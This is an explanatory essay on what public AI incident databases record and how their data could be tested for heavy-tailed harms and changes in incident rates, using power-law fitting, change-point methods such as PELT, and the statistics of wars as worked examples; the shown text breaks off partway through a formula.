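# Can AI incident data show whether harms are heavy-tailed and whether safety is improving?

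## What AI incident databases record

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an artificial intelligence system harmed someone or nearly did. Examples include a delivery robot crashing into a Chicago bus shelter, a fraudster cloning a daughter's voice, and a family blaming a chatbot for a suicide. The idea comes from aviation and computer security, where shared records of accidents and software flaws help engineers avoid repeating them. AI has no comprehensive official register. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general AI reporting laws of the European Union, California and New York cover a narrow set of cases and don't require the authorities to publish the reports they receive. The public record therefore relies mostly on news reports.

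People cite AI incident databases to argue that AI is becoming more dangerous, or safer. In doing so, they often confuse two questions. The first is whether most of the harm comes from many small incidents or a few enormous ones. The second is whether safety is improving, which could mean that incidents are becoming rarer for a given amount of use, or that the typical incident is becoming less severe. Severity here means the size of the harm in one incident, measured in deaths, people affected or money, or on an ordered scale. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because developers could make everyday failures rarer every year while most of the eventual harm still came from one rare disaster that their fixes did nothing to prevent.

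### The AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, and human editors decide what to do with it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, and just 123 named contributors made 4,932 of them. Most of these contributors send in stories they happen to read.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to be a specific event in which the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The harm must also go beyond ordinary annoyance, so a chatbot outage doesn't count unless something worse follows from it. Near misses count if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank clerk stopping a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer. The database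 usually excludes cases where the system's own safeguard worked, such as a robot that detects its own odd movement and shuts itself down. It also excludes forecasts and laboratory failures. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

An incident is an event, and a report is one document about it, such as an article or a court filing. One incident can have many reports. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents drawn from more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). That is about four reports per incident. When a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry follows months later, editors add it to the existing incident.

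That rule works well for a car crash but badly for harm that spreads. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the scandal began or ended. The AIID files it as one incident, though an editor could have filed one for each family. The database also has a single entry for a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, but separate entries for several fake videos about Kosovo's elections. Editors may also file a whole campaign and one episode within it as separate incidents. These choices are reasonable for an archive, but they complicate the study of severity because the size of the largest incidents depends partly on how editors group events.

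In mid-November 2026, the newest incident on the site was number 1828. The total number of incidents is probably a little lower because editors retire duplicates.

### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the daily process. It starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that touch on AI, around 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and if most articles in a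 group get a different label from the group's, the group takes that label. To combine related entries, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new entry's, and a language model checks whether any of them belongs with it.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those. The hazard category is broad, and on 1 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included in it a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. Around the middle of the year, Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 entries on the site, of which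 5,312, more than a third, were hazards. By early December the site showed about 19,533 incidents and hazards together. Because these totals include hazards, they are not counts of actual harms.

Duplicates inflate the count further. AIM gathers articles about an event for four days, so later articles, which routinely include court coverage and retrospectives, are likely to become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained. AIM can also merge separate events. One entry of 1 December combines an attack on Canadian government networks with a hacking test on a simulated network in Britain, and a second entry of the same date appears to cover the Canadian attack again.

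*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) excluded the OECD's AIM from its study of 499 incidents, citing AIM's automatic curation and broader definition of an incident. But automatic curation doesn't vary with a human curator's fatigue or interest in a particular country, and for following a trend, that consistency could matter more than accuracy on each entry. The consistency is limited, however, because the OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and began relabelling older entries.

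### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports and does not collect its own. The model sorts each incident by type of risk and by cause, assigns it a risk level under the EU's AI Act, and rates the harm on a severity scale. Simon Mylius built the tool while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and described it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). A company called Arcola AI now runs the tracker's software.

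A rise that appears in both the tracker and the AIID is therefore only one piece of evidence. The tracker does add information about what the entries describe. MIT reports that the model tagged about half of the incidents as intentional, and that the largest group concerns malicious actors, most of them engaged in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A typical entry is more like a deepfake advertisement for a fake investment than a machine going out of control.

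### What goes into a count

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps an event must pass before it becomes a database entry. The harm must be detectable; someone must recognise AI's part in it; a record must exist and survive; the record must reach someone who reports it; the database must collect the report; and the event must fit the database's definition. If seven in ten of the remaining incidents passed each step, only about 12% would pass all six.

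Incident databases are much more likely to record some kinds of harm than others. A fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates will almost certainly be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model that marks down people from certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Li and colleagues add that databases tend to miss harms that build up over months or years without a triggering event. Because dramatic events are over-represented and slow ones are often absent, the sizes of recorded incidents are a skewed sample of the sizes of real ones.

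The chance that an incident enters the database is its reporting probability. Two more quantities complete the picture. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held, and the incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Together they give the count:

**recorded count = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability**

A database records only the left-hand side of the equation. Suppose a chatbot causes 10 incidents per million conversations in its first year, and its developer halves that rate in the second. The invented figures below show two ways the recorded count could still double.

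| | Year 1 | Year 2, if use grows fourfold | Year 2, if use and press attention both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 400 million | 200 million |
| Incidents per million conversations | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Incidents that happen | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded count | 50 | 100 | 100 |

In both versions of the second year, a conversation is half as risky as before and recorded incidents double. The actual number of incidents doubles in one version and stays the same in the other, but the recorded count can't show which happened. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of what the database misses.

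If the reporting probability stayed the same, it would cancel out when comparing one year with the next, leaving only exposure to estimate. This is unlikely to hold for the AIID. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database gained 148 new incidents between May and July 2026. News of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards in time. At least fifteen of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, and Atherton says that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurred. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, for February to April 2026, reports 109 new incidents. Many came from similar searches across the Balkans, including one from 2023 in which a fake video used the footballer Luka Modrić. The count for a given year therefore keeps rising long after the year ends,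 at a pace that depends on what an editor chooses to look for. For AIM, the formula must also include the number of entries per incident, because of the duplicates.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose exposure and reporting were both known perfectly. The distribution of harm could still defeat a simple comparison of averages.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore, and a few of them can outweigh all the rest. Deaths in war are an example. If a hundred wars each killed 10,000 soldiers, adding one on the scale of the Second World War, with roughly 16 million battle deaths, would raise the average to nearly 170,000, and that one war would account for about 94% of all the deaths. Human height is not heavy-tailed. Adding the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, who stood 2.72 metres, to a group of a thousand men would raise their average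 height by about a millimetre.

When harms are heavy-tailed, the average of past harms is a poor guide to future harms. If 999 of every 1,000 incidents involving a technology kill one person and the remaining one kills 10,000, the true average is about 11 deaths per incident. A database of 500 incidents has a 61% chance of containing no disaster, in which case its average is one death. If it contains one disaster, its average is about 21. Its average can never be 11, and is more likely to be too low than too high.

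For the same reason, average deaths per incident can fall even when the technology is no safer. In two consecutive batches of 500 incidents from this unchanging technology, the first includes a disaster and the second doesn't nearly a quarter of the time. The average then falls by at least 95%, and people will probably attribute the drop to a new safety policy.

Whether AI harms are heavy-tailed has to be tested, and the study of war is a good source of methods. Large wars are few, and their death tolls range from thousands to tens of millions. Researchers have also argued for years over a famous claim of improvement, that the "long peace" since 1945 reflects a lasting decline in war rather than chance.

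## How heavy tails and changes over time are tested

Researchers who study war use one kind of test to measure how heavy the tail of a distribution is and another to look for a date when events became rarer or milder. Both tests need only a list of events with a date and a size for each, which an AI incident database can supply for at least some kinds of harm.

### Power laws

The usual model of a heavy tail is the power law. A quantity follows a power law above a threshold, xmin, if the chance that it exceeds x is

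**P(X > x) = (x / xmin)^−ζ**

The tail exponent is written ζ (zeta), and smaller values mean heavier tails. When ζ is 1, doubling the size halves the chance of exceeding it, so an event that kills more than 2,000 people is half as likely as one that kills more than 1,000. When ζ is 2, doubling the size cuts the chance to a quarter. The tail of an exponential distribution falls much faster. If incidents killed ten people on average and their sizes were exponential, about one in 22,000 would kill more than 100, and practically none would kill more than 1,000.

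Many papers instead report the density exponent α (alpha), which is ζ + 1, while others use alpha for the tail exponent ζ. Readers need to know which convention a paper follows, because an alpha of 1.6 describes a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite if alpha is the density exponent, but a much lighter tail with a finite mean if alpha is the tail exponent.

On logarithmic axes, the formula is a straight line with slope −ζ. For more than a century, people have therefore plotted event sizes on these axes and inferred a power law when they saw a line. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) explains why a line isn't proof. It plots samples of 100 values from a power law, an exponential and a lognormal (a distribution whose logarithm follows a bell curve), and all three look roughly straight. The density of a lognormal is a parabola on logarithmic axes,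 and a short stretch of a wide parabola is hard to tell from a line.

The slope of the line is unreliable too. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5 and fitted lines to their histograms. The estimates were 1.39 or 1.19, depending on the width of the bins, with error bars too small to reach 2.5. Lines fitted to the cumulative curve came closer, at about 2.48, but the usual error formula is wrong for them because neighbouring points on that curve share most of their data. Goldstein, Morris and Yen's *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also found line-fitting biased and inaccurate, and recommended maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable.

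### Fitting and testing a power law

The first of four steps in the procedure of Clauset and colleagues is to choose the threshold above which observations count as the tail, because real data seldom follow a power law over their whole range. A threshold that is too low biases the exponent by including ordinary events, and one that is too high discards good data. Clauset and colleagues fit a power law to the data above each candidate threshold and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted model. They keep the threshold with the smallest distance.

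The next step is the exponent. If n tail events have sizes x₁ to xₙ, the estimate and its standard error are

**α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / xmin)**

**standard error = (α − 1) / √n**

To estimate the tail exponent ζ, the analyst averages the logarithm of x/xmin and takes the reciprocal, because that logarithm has an average of 1/ζ when sizes follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 tail events as a rule of thumb. With fewer, the estimate is noticeably biased upward. With ten events, it is 11% too high on average, which makes the tail look lighter than it is.

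The formula above can be far off for counts of deaths because they are whole numbers. On whole-number data with a true density exponent of 2.5 and a threshold of 1, it gave 4.46. Using it on a list of incidents with one or two deaths each will therefore badly understate how heavy the tail is. Replacing xmin with xmin − ½ inside the logarithm gives results accurate to about 1% once the threshold is 6 or more. For smaller thresholds, there is an exact method that has to be solved numerically.

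An estimated exponent is not evidence that the data follow a power law, because maximum likelihood returns an exponent for any data, as *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out. The third step therefore tests the fit by simulation. The analyst generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, refits each one, and records its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that fit worse than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less.

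Here a high p-value supports the hypothesis, but only weakly. With 100 or fewer observations, the average p-value in their trials stayed above 0.1 even when the data came from a lognormal or exponential distribution.

The last step compares the power law with another distribution, the lognormal. For each observation, the analyst subtracts the log of its probability density under the lognormal from the log of its density under the power law, then adds up the differences. A positive total favours the power law. A second p-value shows whether the total is far enough from zero for its sign to be reliable.

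Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other people had described as power laws. The power law passed the simulation test in 17 of them, but the evidence for it was truly convincing in only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The lognormal remained plausible in nearly all the data sets, including wars and terrorist attacks, while the exponential could be ruled out in all but three. So it is often possible to show that a tail is heavy without being able to show that it is a power law. The weaker finding may be enough to tell whether a few events account for most of the harm. It isn't enough to predict events larger than any on record, because two curves that agree over the observed range can differ enormously beyond it.

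### How far to trust the threshold

The weakest part of the procedure is the choice of threshold. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, tested the method on data that followed a power law exactly from the lowest value up, so the right choice was to keep all of it. The method discarded more than a quarter of the data in about a quarter of cases, and more than half in 8% of cases. The variance of the estimated exponent was 88% larger than necessary. The standard error formula treats the threshold as known, so the usual 95% confidence interval missed the true value more than 8% of the time, instead of 5%.

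Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and agree that this method tends to set it too high. That matters most for small data sets, because a higher threshold leaves fewer events to fit. Their own minimum for any fit is about 20 events above the threshold, however large the full data set. A partial remedy, recommended by Clauset and colleagues, is to resample the data at random many times, repeat the whole procedure on each resample, and report how much the threshold and exponent vary.

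### The Hill estimator and the generalized Pareto distribution

Statisticians in insurance and hydrology use closely related methods under different names. The Hill estimator is the average of ln(x/xmin) over the k largest observations, where the threshold xmin is the next largest observation. It estimates 1/ζ, which these fields call the shape parameter, ξ (xi). Apart from how the threshold is chosen, the calculation is the same as for α. The analyst usually plots the estimate for many values of k and looks for a stretch where it stays level. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, show that the plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta levels off at a tail exponent of about 0.85. They also warn that some data produce no level stretch.

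The generalized Pareto distribution is more flexible. It describes the excess y of an event over a threshold:

**P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

where σ (sigma) sets the scale. Under mild conditions the excesses over a high enough threshold follow this formula approximately, whatever the distribution of the data as a whole. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with ζ = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, sizes have a finite maximum. An analyst who uses this distribution doesn't have to assume a heavy tail in advance, and can find that there isn't one.

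The flexible method is less precise than the Hill estimator. With n tail events, its standard error for ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n for the Hill estimator. If the true ξ is 0.5, the flexible method's standard error is three times as large, so it needs nine times as many events to be equally precise. The Hill estimator is more precise because it assumes that the tail is a power law, which is often the point in dispute.

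### A worked example

In an invented example, ten losses exceed a threshold of $1 million. In millions of dollars, they are 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2, 2.6, 3.7, 5.5, 9, 20 and 150. The natural logarithms of these values add up to 15.69, so the estimated tail exponent is 10/15.69, or 0.64. Its standard error is 0.64/√10, or 0.20.

| | All ten losses | Without the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ln(x/xmin) | 15.69 | 10.68 |
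| Tail exponent | 0.64 ± 0.20 | 0.84 ± 0.28 |
| Mean loss | 19.7 | 5.2 |

The largest loss makes up 76% of the total. If it were missing from the database, the mean loss would fall to just over a quarter of its value. The exponent would change by only about one standard error, because the formula uses the logarithm of each loss. The loss of 150 is 75 times the loss of 2, but it adds only about seven times as much to the sum of logarithms.

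Ten losses are still too few to establish much. Two standard errors either side of the estimated exponent of 0.64 give a range from about 0.23 to 1.04. The power law fits very well, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.066 when the smallest possible with ten points is 0.05. But a lognormal restricted to values above 1 fits equally well, with a log-likelihood only 0.04 higher. The lognormal has a mean of about 84, while the fitted power law has an infinite mean.

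### What infinite means and variances imply

The mean is infinite whenever ζ is 1 or less. Sorting events into bands that double in size (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on) shows why. Events in each band are twice as large as those in the band before and 2^ζ times rarer. If ζ is 2, each band contributes half as much harm as the one before, and the total stays finite. If ζ is 1, each band contributes the same amount, and since the bands never end, the total has no limit. At 0.64, each band contributes nearly 30% more than the one before. The variance depends on squared sizes, so it is infinite whenever ζ is 2 or less.

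Any real sample has a finite average, but as Chen and Wang explain, this average need not settle down as data accumulate. With a tail exponent of 0.64, a sample ten times larger typically has an average about 3.7 times higher, because it is more likely to include an extremely large loss. We should therefore expect a longer record to show a higher average loss, even if the technology has not changed. Losses from natural disasters can have similarly heavy tails. The estimates Chen and Wang collect include tail exponents of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and about 0.7 for some windstorm losses.

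When the tail exponent ζ is between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but the sample average approaches it slowly. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many observations when the variance is finite, eight times as many when ζ is 1.5, and more than 400 times as many when ζ is 1.13. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) uses 1.13 for the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total. More than nine in ten observations from that distribution fall below its mean, so the average of a small sample will usually be too low.

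Taleb proposes estimating the tail exponent ζ first and calculating the mean from it. For a pure power law above a threshold xmin, the mean is xmin × ζ/(ζ − 1). This method uses all the tail events to estimate how much events that haven't happened yet contribute to the mean, and it is usually more accurate than the plain average. It is still fragile when the exponent is near 1, as it often is in disaster data. An exponent of 1.2 gives a mean of 6 times the threshold and 1.1 gives 11 times, and distinguishing the two with any confidence takes several hundred tail events.

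An unchanging technology can go through long lulls that make it look safer. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law with today's average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would meet long runs of tiny people between the giants, even though the heights come from a stationary model, whose rules don't change over time.

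### When harm has an upper limit

No incident can kill more people than are alive, or destroy more wealth than exists. The true mean harm is therefore finite, but this may not solve the problem.

Assuming a maximum possible loss makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends almost entirely on that maximum. Suppose the losses in the worked example follow the fitted power law up to a maximum. The mean is about 20 if the maximum is 1,000, about 260 if it is a million, and about 3,200 if it is a billion. The ten losses give no information about which maximum is right, so an analyst who picks one for convenience is in effect picking the mean.

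Sometimes the data do contain information about the limit. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, describe two ways for a power law to end. In truncation, sizes cannot exceed a maximum, such as the total value of the buildings in an area. In tempering, the chance of larger sizes starts to fall faster than the power law predicts, for example because insurers inspect the largest claims more closely. Both make the plot of the data bend downward at the largest sizes. Albrecher and Beirlant find this bend in about the fifteen worst years of German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, and estimate a maximum annual loss of 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings.

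This works only if some events have come close to the limit. When the limit lies far above anything on record, the plot has no bend, and the analyst has to take the maximum from outside the data, as in work on war deaths that uses a transformation called the dual distribution. The infinite-mean model is then best read as a warning that, over the observed range, larger events add more to the total than smaller ones, with no sign yet of where that stops.

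### Testing for one change in a rate

The simplest test of whether incidents have become rarer compares two periods. It starts from the assumption that incidents occur independently at a constant rate, so their counts follow a Poisson distribution. A date when the rate changes is called a change point.

Suppose a database holds these invented counts of incidents for eight quarters: 7, 6, 13, 10, 6, 4, 5, 5. The first year has 36 and the second has 20. If use was the same in both years and the rate never changed, the best estimate for each year is 28. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better two separate rates fit than one:

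**LR = 2 × [k₁ ln(k₁/e₁) + k₂ ln(k₂/e₂)]**

where k₁ and k₂ are the observed counts and e₁ and e₂ the expected ones. Here LR = 2 × [36 ln(36/28) + 20 ln(20/28)], which is 4.64. If the rate is truly constant, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. By the usual standard the fall is significant.

The expected counts depend on exposure, so a change in use can reverse the result. If use halved in the second year, a constant rate per use predicts about 37 incidents in the first year and 19 in the second. LR drops to 0.14, so the fall in use is enough to explain the fall in incidents. If use doubled instead, LR rises to 22, which is very strong evidence that the rate fell. The test can't correct for a change in the probability that an incident is reported.

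Clustering can also make the test misleading. When one editor's search adds a batch of incidents, as with those from Kosovo, the incidents aren't independent, and the counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, which is called overdispersion. If the variance of the counts is twice their mean, a rough correction is to divide LR by two. In the example, this reduces LR to 2.32, below the threshold of 3.84.

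### Why searching for a date needs a stricter test

The threshold of 3.84 is right only if the analyst chose the date before seeing the data, perhaps because a new safety rule took effect that day. With eight quarters of data, an analyst could test seven possible dates for a change and report the strongest result. If the seven tests were independent, at least one would pass the threshold by chance 30% of the time when nothing had changed. The true figure is lower because neighbouring dates split the data in nearly the same way, but it is well above the 5% for a single date chosen in advance.

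A safe correction divides the 5% among the seven dates, which raises the threshold for LR from 3.84 to about 7.2. This is somewhat stricter than necessary because the tests overlap. Simulating many series with a constant rate would give a more exact threshold. In the example, the end of the first year has the highest LR of the seven dates, but its 4.64 is below the corrected threshold and no longer counts as evidence of a change.

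The stricter threshold also applies to informal searches, such as looking at a chart to see where the line drops and then testing that date. It applies too when a company announces six safety measures in a year and credits whichever one came before a fall in incidents.

### Finding several changes with PELT

A rate can change more than once, and the number of ways to divide a series into periods grows quickly with its length. Eight quarters can be divided in 128 ways, and forty quarters in about 550 billion. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduced a method called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) that finds the best division without checking them all.

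PELT scores each segment between two changes by how badly a single rate describes its counts. A common score is twice the negative log-likelihood. For Poisson counts, leaving out a constant that is the same for every division, this is 2 Σ y ln(y/m), where y is each count and m is the segment's average. Adding changes can only lower the total score, and making every quarter its own segment would bring it to zero, so PELT adds a penalty, β (beta), for each change. It then finds the best division, which is the one with the smallest sum of scores and penalties.

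It works through the series from left to right:

1. For each quarter s, work out F(s), the lowest penalised cost of everything up to and including s. Start with F(0) = −β, so that the first segment carries no penalty.
2. To get F(s), consider every earlier quarter t after which the last change might have come. Add F(t), the cost of the segment from t + 1 to s, and β. The smallest total is F(s).
3. Write down which t gave the smallest total.
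4. Prune the list. If F(t) plus the cost of the segment from t + 1 to s is already at least F(s), drop t for good.
5. At the end of the series, read the changes backwards from the notes in step 3.

With a penalty of 3.84 per change, adding a change within the first four quarters does not lower the total, so F(4) is 3.28, the total with no change. Over all eight quarters, the total with no change is 8.32. With the last change after the fourth quarter, the total is 7.53, made up of 3.28 for the first year, 0.40 for the second and 3.84 for the penalty (the parts are rounded). This is the lowest total, so PELT reports one change, at the end of the first year.

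PELT prunes once before that, at the seventh quarter. If the last change came after the first quarter, quarters two to seven would form one segment, at a cost of 7.59, which is higher than the 7.53 for F(7). Whatever counts come later, a last change after the seventh quarter will do at least as well as one after the first, because splitting a segment never raises its cost. PELT can therefore drop the first quarter as a candidate without missing the best answer.

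Dropping one candidate barely reduces the computation in this example. In a long series that keeps changing, pruning keeps the list of candidates short, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the series instead of its square. If changes are rare, pruning may not reduce the computation. Incident series are short enough that speed matters little, and it is more important that PELT is exact. An older method, binary segmentation, finds the best single change, splits the series there, and repeats the process on each part. It is fast, but it doesn't correct an early split in the wrong place.

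### The penalty decides the number of changes

"Exact" means only that PELT finds the true minimum of the cost and penalty it was given. It is no guarantee that the changes are real. The same eight counts give three different histories as the penalty rises:

| Penalty per change | Where the figure comes from | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | Akaike's criterion, one new rate | Two: a rise after the 2nd quarter, a fall after the 4th |
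| 2.08 | Bayesian criterion, ln 8 | The same two |
| 3.84 | 5% test of one date fixed in advance | One: a fall after the 4th quarter |
| 7.24 | 5% test shared among seven dates | None |

Akaike's criterion and the Bayesian information criterion are standard rules for deciding whether to use a more complicated model. Killick and colleagues give their penalties as 2p and p ln n, where p is the number of parameters that each change adds and n is the number of observations. If the date counts as a parameter as well as the new rate, both penalties double, and only one of the two changes in the table remains. Two analysts could therefore analyze the same database correctly and report different changes. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) offers a partial solution, which is to run the method across a range of penalties and see which changes persist. In the example,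 the method detects the fall after the fourth quarter at any penalty up to 4.64, but stops detecting the rise before it at 2.81.

### Changes in the size of events

The change-point tests described so far look for changes in how often incidents happen. Testing whether incidents have become milder is harder, because heavy tails make methods that compare averages unreliable. These methods can treat one enormous event as a short separate period, with a change point before it and another after it.

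*A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) deals with this by changing PELT's cost function to compare the whole distribution of sizes before and after a candidate date, without assuming a particular formula for the distribution. An extremely large value then counts as just one more large value, and its exact size hardly matters.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, tested many combinations of method and penalty before using any on wars. They simulated 1,000 series of 600 power-law values in which the density exponent rose from 2.05 to 2.55 halfway through. This is a large change, since it cuts the chance that an event above the starting threshold is at least 100 times that threshold from about 0.8% to 0.08%. Most combinations failed to find that there was exactly one change. With the Akaike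 and Bayesian penalties, the methods often found too many changes, even when they used the distribution-based cost. Methods limited to at most one change did best, but Fagan and colleagues set them aside because history might contain several. They chose the distribution-based version of PELT, with a stricter form of the Bayesian penalty and a search over a range of penalties.

The simulated series had 300 tail events before the change and 300 after, all recorded without error, and few real disaster records come close to that.

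## Evidence from wars: have large conflicts become rarer?

The record of wars is far smaller. The most widely used list, from the Correlates of War project, contains 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Statisticians have argued for more than a decade about whether war has declined, and some have reached opposite conclusions from these 95 wars.

### The long peace and Richardson's model

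In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades since 1945 the "long peace" because there had not been another world war. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this peace was part of a much longer decline in many kinds of violence, from homicide to torture. He attributed the decline to the growing influence of empathy, self-control and reason.

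People have announced a long peace before. Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, quote the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining in Europe. Buckle pointed to nearly forty years of peace before the most recent fighting and asked what had caused the improvement, but the following century was the deadliest in history.

The main alternative to the long-peace hypothesis is a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied wars between 1820 and 1945. He proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars begin at random at a constant rate, so the number that begin in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The gaps between wars are then memoryless, meaning that how long the current peace has lasted does not help predict how much longer it will last. The model is stationary, so any trend in the histories it generates is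 due to chance.

### A test on 95 wars

Clauset tested both rules. A power law with a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The tail exponent is therefore 0.53, which implies an infinite mean and makes wars ten times as deadly only about 3.4 times as rare. The p-value for the fit is 0.78, so the war sizes are consistent with a power law. The p-value for the constant rate is 0.13, just above the 0.1 cut-off for rejecting it.

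To look for a decline, Clauset counted the deadliest quarter of the wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen of these large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, about half the earlier rate.

Clauset then simulated alternative histories to see whether chance could explain the difference. Each history kept the start years of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes, with repeats allowed, so a war was as likely to be large after 1945 as before. Of these histories, 62% contain a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contain a burst like that of 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

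The 62% is the chance of finding such a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. The chance of finding one in the postwar decades specifically is much lower. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports 38 wars between states since 1946. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, as in the record as a whole, five or fewer would be large only about 6% of the time. The 6% would be the right figure if somebody had picked 1945 as the dividing line before seeing what followed. But people notice quiet periods wherever they fall, as Buckle's forty years show, and the 62% allows for this.

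The same model gives a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. This estimate depends heavily on a single event, because only one of the 95 wars was that large. It comes from applying that one-in-95 frequency to the roughly 52 new wars that begin each century at the historical rate.

### A hundred more years

Clauset also asked how long the postwar pattern would have to last before it counted as evidence of a change. In each simulated year after 2003, a new war begins with a fixed probability that matches the historical average of one every 1.91 years, and its size again comes from the historical record. Clauset compared the running total of large wars in these histories with the total if the postwar pace of one every 12.8 years continued. The pattern becomes statistically significant once 95% of the simulated histories have accumulated more large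 wars than that pace would produce.

This takes about 100 years from 2003. If no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

A change in the rate of large wars takes a long time to detect because such wars are rare at both the historical and the postwar rate. On average, a century would bring about 13 of them at the historical rate and about eight at the postwar rate. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce eight or fewer in nearly one century out of ten. The rate of a rare event could therefore halve, saving millions of lives, without the change being statistically detectable for generations.

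### Two thousand years of wars

Going further back in time provides more data. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the year 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. It includes civil wars and killings by some dictatorships, and it counts civilians as well as soldiers. Its figure for the Second World War is therefore about 73 million deaths, compared with 16.6 million battle deaths in the Correlates of War data.

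The tail is again extremely heavy. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths and estimated its shape parameter at 1.50 ± 0.12. That corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.67, not far from Clauset's 0.53. The mean death toll for conflicts on the list was about 1.07 million, while the median was 40,000.

Taken literally, an exponent of 0.67 means an infinite mean, which is impossible for war deaths. Cirillo and Taleb handle this with the dual distribution. They convert each death toll Y into a new quantity Z that has no upper limit:

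**Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)]**

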